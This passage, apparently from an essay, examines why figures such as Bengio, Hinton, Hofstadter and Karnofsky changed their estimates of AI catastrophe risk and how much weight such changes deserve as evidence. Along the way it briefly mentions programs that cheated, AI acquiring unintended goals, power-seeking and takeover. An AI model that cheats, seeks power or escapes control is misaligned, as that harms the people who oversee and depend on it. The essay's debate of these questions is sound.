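Two of the worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project briefly explained why they lowered their estimates. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures had spoken out. This forecaster had gained confidence in people rather than in AI, so the estimate should rise again if the political response fades.

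The other person became less worried after learning more about how often species died out once humans appeared, just as Bengio became more worried after learning more about what AI could do.

Someone could also change their mind because of an objection to the argument itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, but humans ended up wanting sex and inventing contraception, so an AI system might also end up with goals its makers never intended. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, whose view Chivers reports in UnHerd, thinks that training is more like human learning, and that this makes strange and dangerous goals unlikely. If Pope is right, a person who became worried because of the comparison with evolution would have good reason to worry less. Pope and his colleague Nora Belrose still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover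 at about 1%.

Other people might stop worrying for a weaker reason, which is that they decide a language model only matches patterns and doesn't want anything. Chivers replies that a chess program protects its king and attacks its opponent's, so it acts as though it wants to win, whether or not we call that wanting. Someone who stops worrying for this reason may have changed her view of machine minds without finding a fault in the argument about what machines will do.

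A person can also become more hopeful without becoming less worried. By the time he spoke to Zhao, Hinton thought that giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child might be a solution. But he still described his mission as warning people that AI might not need us once it is smarter than we are.

### What set off the changes

The five main accounts mention different triggers. A dash means that the trigger plays no clear part in the account.

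| Person | Surprise at what AI could do | An argument | Other people | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Russell's book had little effect at first | Hinton's case for digital superiority | His grandchild |
| Hinton | – | Digital copies can share what they learn | – | – |
| Hofstadter | Two decades of unexpected successes | – | Mentions Hinton's regret | – |
| Karnofsky | Progress in deep learning, a lesser factor | Came to doubt his own objection | How experts reacted to *Superintelligence* | – |
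| Chivers | A few examples of programs that cheated | The case he studied for his book | Surveys of researchers | A remark about his children |

Bengio and Hofstadter mostly credit seeing computers do things they had firmly believed computers couldn't do. Chivers and the blogger credit reading and talking to people at length. Karnofsky did plenty of both, but he was moved most by how other people responded to a book whose message he already knew. An idea from his own research prompted Hinton to change his mind.

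This difference makes sense. A scientist who has spent 30 years trying to make machines reason can tell when a new system does something that shouldn't yet be possible. A journalist is less able to judge this, so he has to rely more on arguments and on what experts think.

Bengio's case also suggests that reading can have a delayed effect. A survey taken just after he finished Russell's book, or a month later, would have recorded little change. But when GPT-4 appeared, he already understood why a machine cleverer than people might be dangerous, and the book may have determined how he interpreted the surprise. If so, reading experiments that follow people for a month could miss much of an argument's effect. However, many people were alarmed by ChatGPT without having read Russell, so we can't be sure that the book made a difference.

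Two accounts mention children, and in both they seem to make the danger feel real rather than more probable. Chivers took his probabilities from surveys, but his children gave him a reason to care about a 1% chance he might otherwise have ignored.

### What such accounts can't tell us

People describe their earlier views from the standpoint of their present ones. Bengio writes that he used to be "somehow looking the other way" from the possibility of catastrophe. In 2019 he may have felt that he was sensibly concentrating on nearer problems, and if GPT-4 had been a disappointment, he might still describe his earlier view that way. Karnofsky asked himself whether he had rejected the risk because he was stubborn or wanted to avoid low-status people, and it didn't feel that way to him. Bengio found a hidden motive and Karnofsky didn't, but neither could check whether he was right. Research on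 motivated reasoning suggests that people often don't notice their motives even at the time.

Records from the time are more reliable than later recollections. Karnofsky could quote what he had written in 2012 and June 2014, so his readers can see what he believed before he knew how things would turn out. Records also show that Hofstadter was already privately worried years before the interview that made his change of mind famous.

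Journalists also change these stories. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He never said so, and he wrote his essay partly to explain what he had meant.

People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it than people who don't, and those who become more worried probably write more than those who become less worried. Suppose 1,000 researchers think about AI risk for a year. Thirty become much more worried, 30 become much less worried, and the rest don't change their minds. Half of the more worried group publish an essay about the change, one in ten of the less worried group do, and nobody else does. Anyone looking for such essays will find 15 by people who became more worried and three by people who became less worried, although overall opinion hasn't shifted.

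Even perfectly accurate accounts would be a poor guide to how the public changes its mind. ChatGPT shocked Bengio because it contradicted his expectations about language models, but most people had no such expectations. Most people also didn't help build the technology, so they have less guilt to face and less of a reputation to protect. Karnofsky had eight years to consider the risk and researchers who would answer his questions, while the person who concluded from Siri's mistakes that dangerous AI wasn't close was relying only on their experience with a phone.

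### What one expert's change of mind is worth

Suppose Carmen thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction. She knows of 1,000 senior AI researchers, and she would expect 300 of them to become more worried after seeing GPT-4 if AI is going to cause extinction, and 150 if it isn't. Then she reads a newspaper article about one researcher who became more worried. The newspaper would have had well over 100 such people to choose from in either case, so the article should barely change her estimate.

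It would be different if she had picked one researcher beforehand and then found that he had become more worried. That finding is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, so her estimate should rise from 5% to about 9.5%.

Hinton and Bengio come close to passing this test, because anyone listing the leading figures in AI before 2023 would have included them. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. If Carmen had picked these three, she would have found that two became alarmed and LeCun didn't. If the three had reached their views independently, her estimate should rise to about 15%. But Hinton and Bengio had seen the same systems, and Bengio cites a talk by Hinton. If she counts Hinton and Bengio as one case, it should rise only to about 8%. Adding Hofstadter, who had also heard Hinton, would help less than adding someone who knew none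 of them.

She should also ask what the experts changed their minds about. Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter were mainly surprised by how soon machines might match or overtake people. Bengio and Hinton, at least, have expertise on this that she lacks. But in Carlsmith's version of the argument, powerful AI is only the first of six steps. Nothing that surprised these three in 2023 answers Thorstad's objection to the steps about seeking power. Bengio also concluded that nobody knows how to make AI agents controllable, which supports another step. But he had only recently begun to read about that question, so his judgement on it deserves less weight than his judgement of GPT-4.

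A scientist who once thought human-level AI might be centuries away and now expects it within 20 years has shown that he can learn from evidence, but also that he can be badly wrong about timing. Carmen also needs to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If using GPT-4 already made her more worried, then learning that it worried Bengio should add to her worry only if he could see something in it that she couldn't.

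*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that counting the experts who hold a belief is a poor substitute for evidence, because they may all have the same biases. An essayist in The Point reluctantly takes the other side, and thinks we ought to adjust our beliefs when others disagree with us, even if we dislike the company they keep. The essayist finds the style of thinking around AI risk unpleasant, and was put off by a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and has since disavowed.

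The forecasters' question about whether three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk is a fairer way to use changes of mind as evidence. Nobody can choose the names afterwards to suit a story, and the question covers changes towards less worry, which seldom make the news. A matching question could be how many of five named prominent sceptics will double their estimates.
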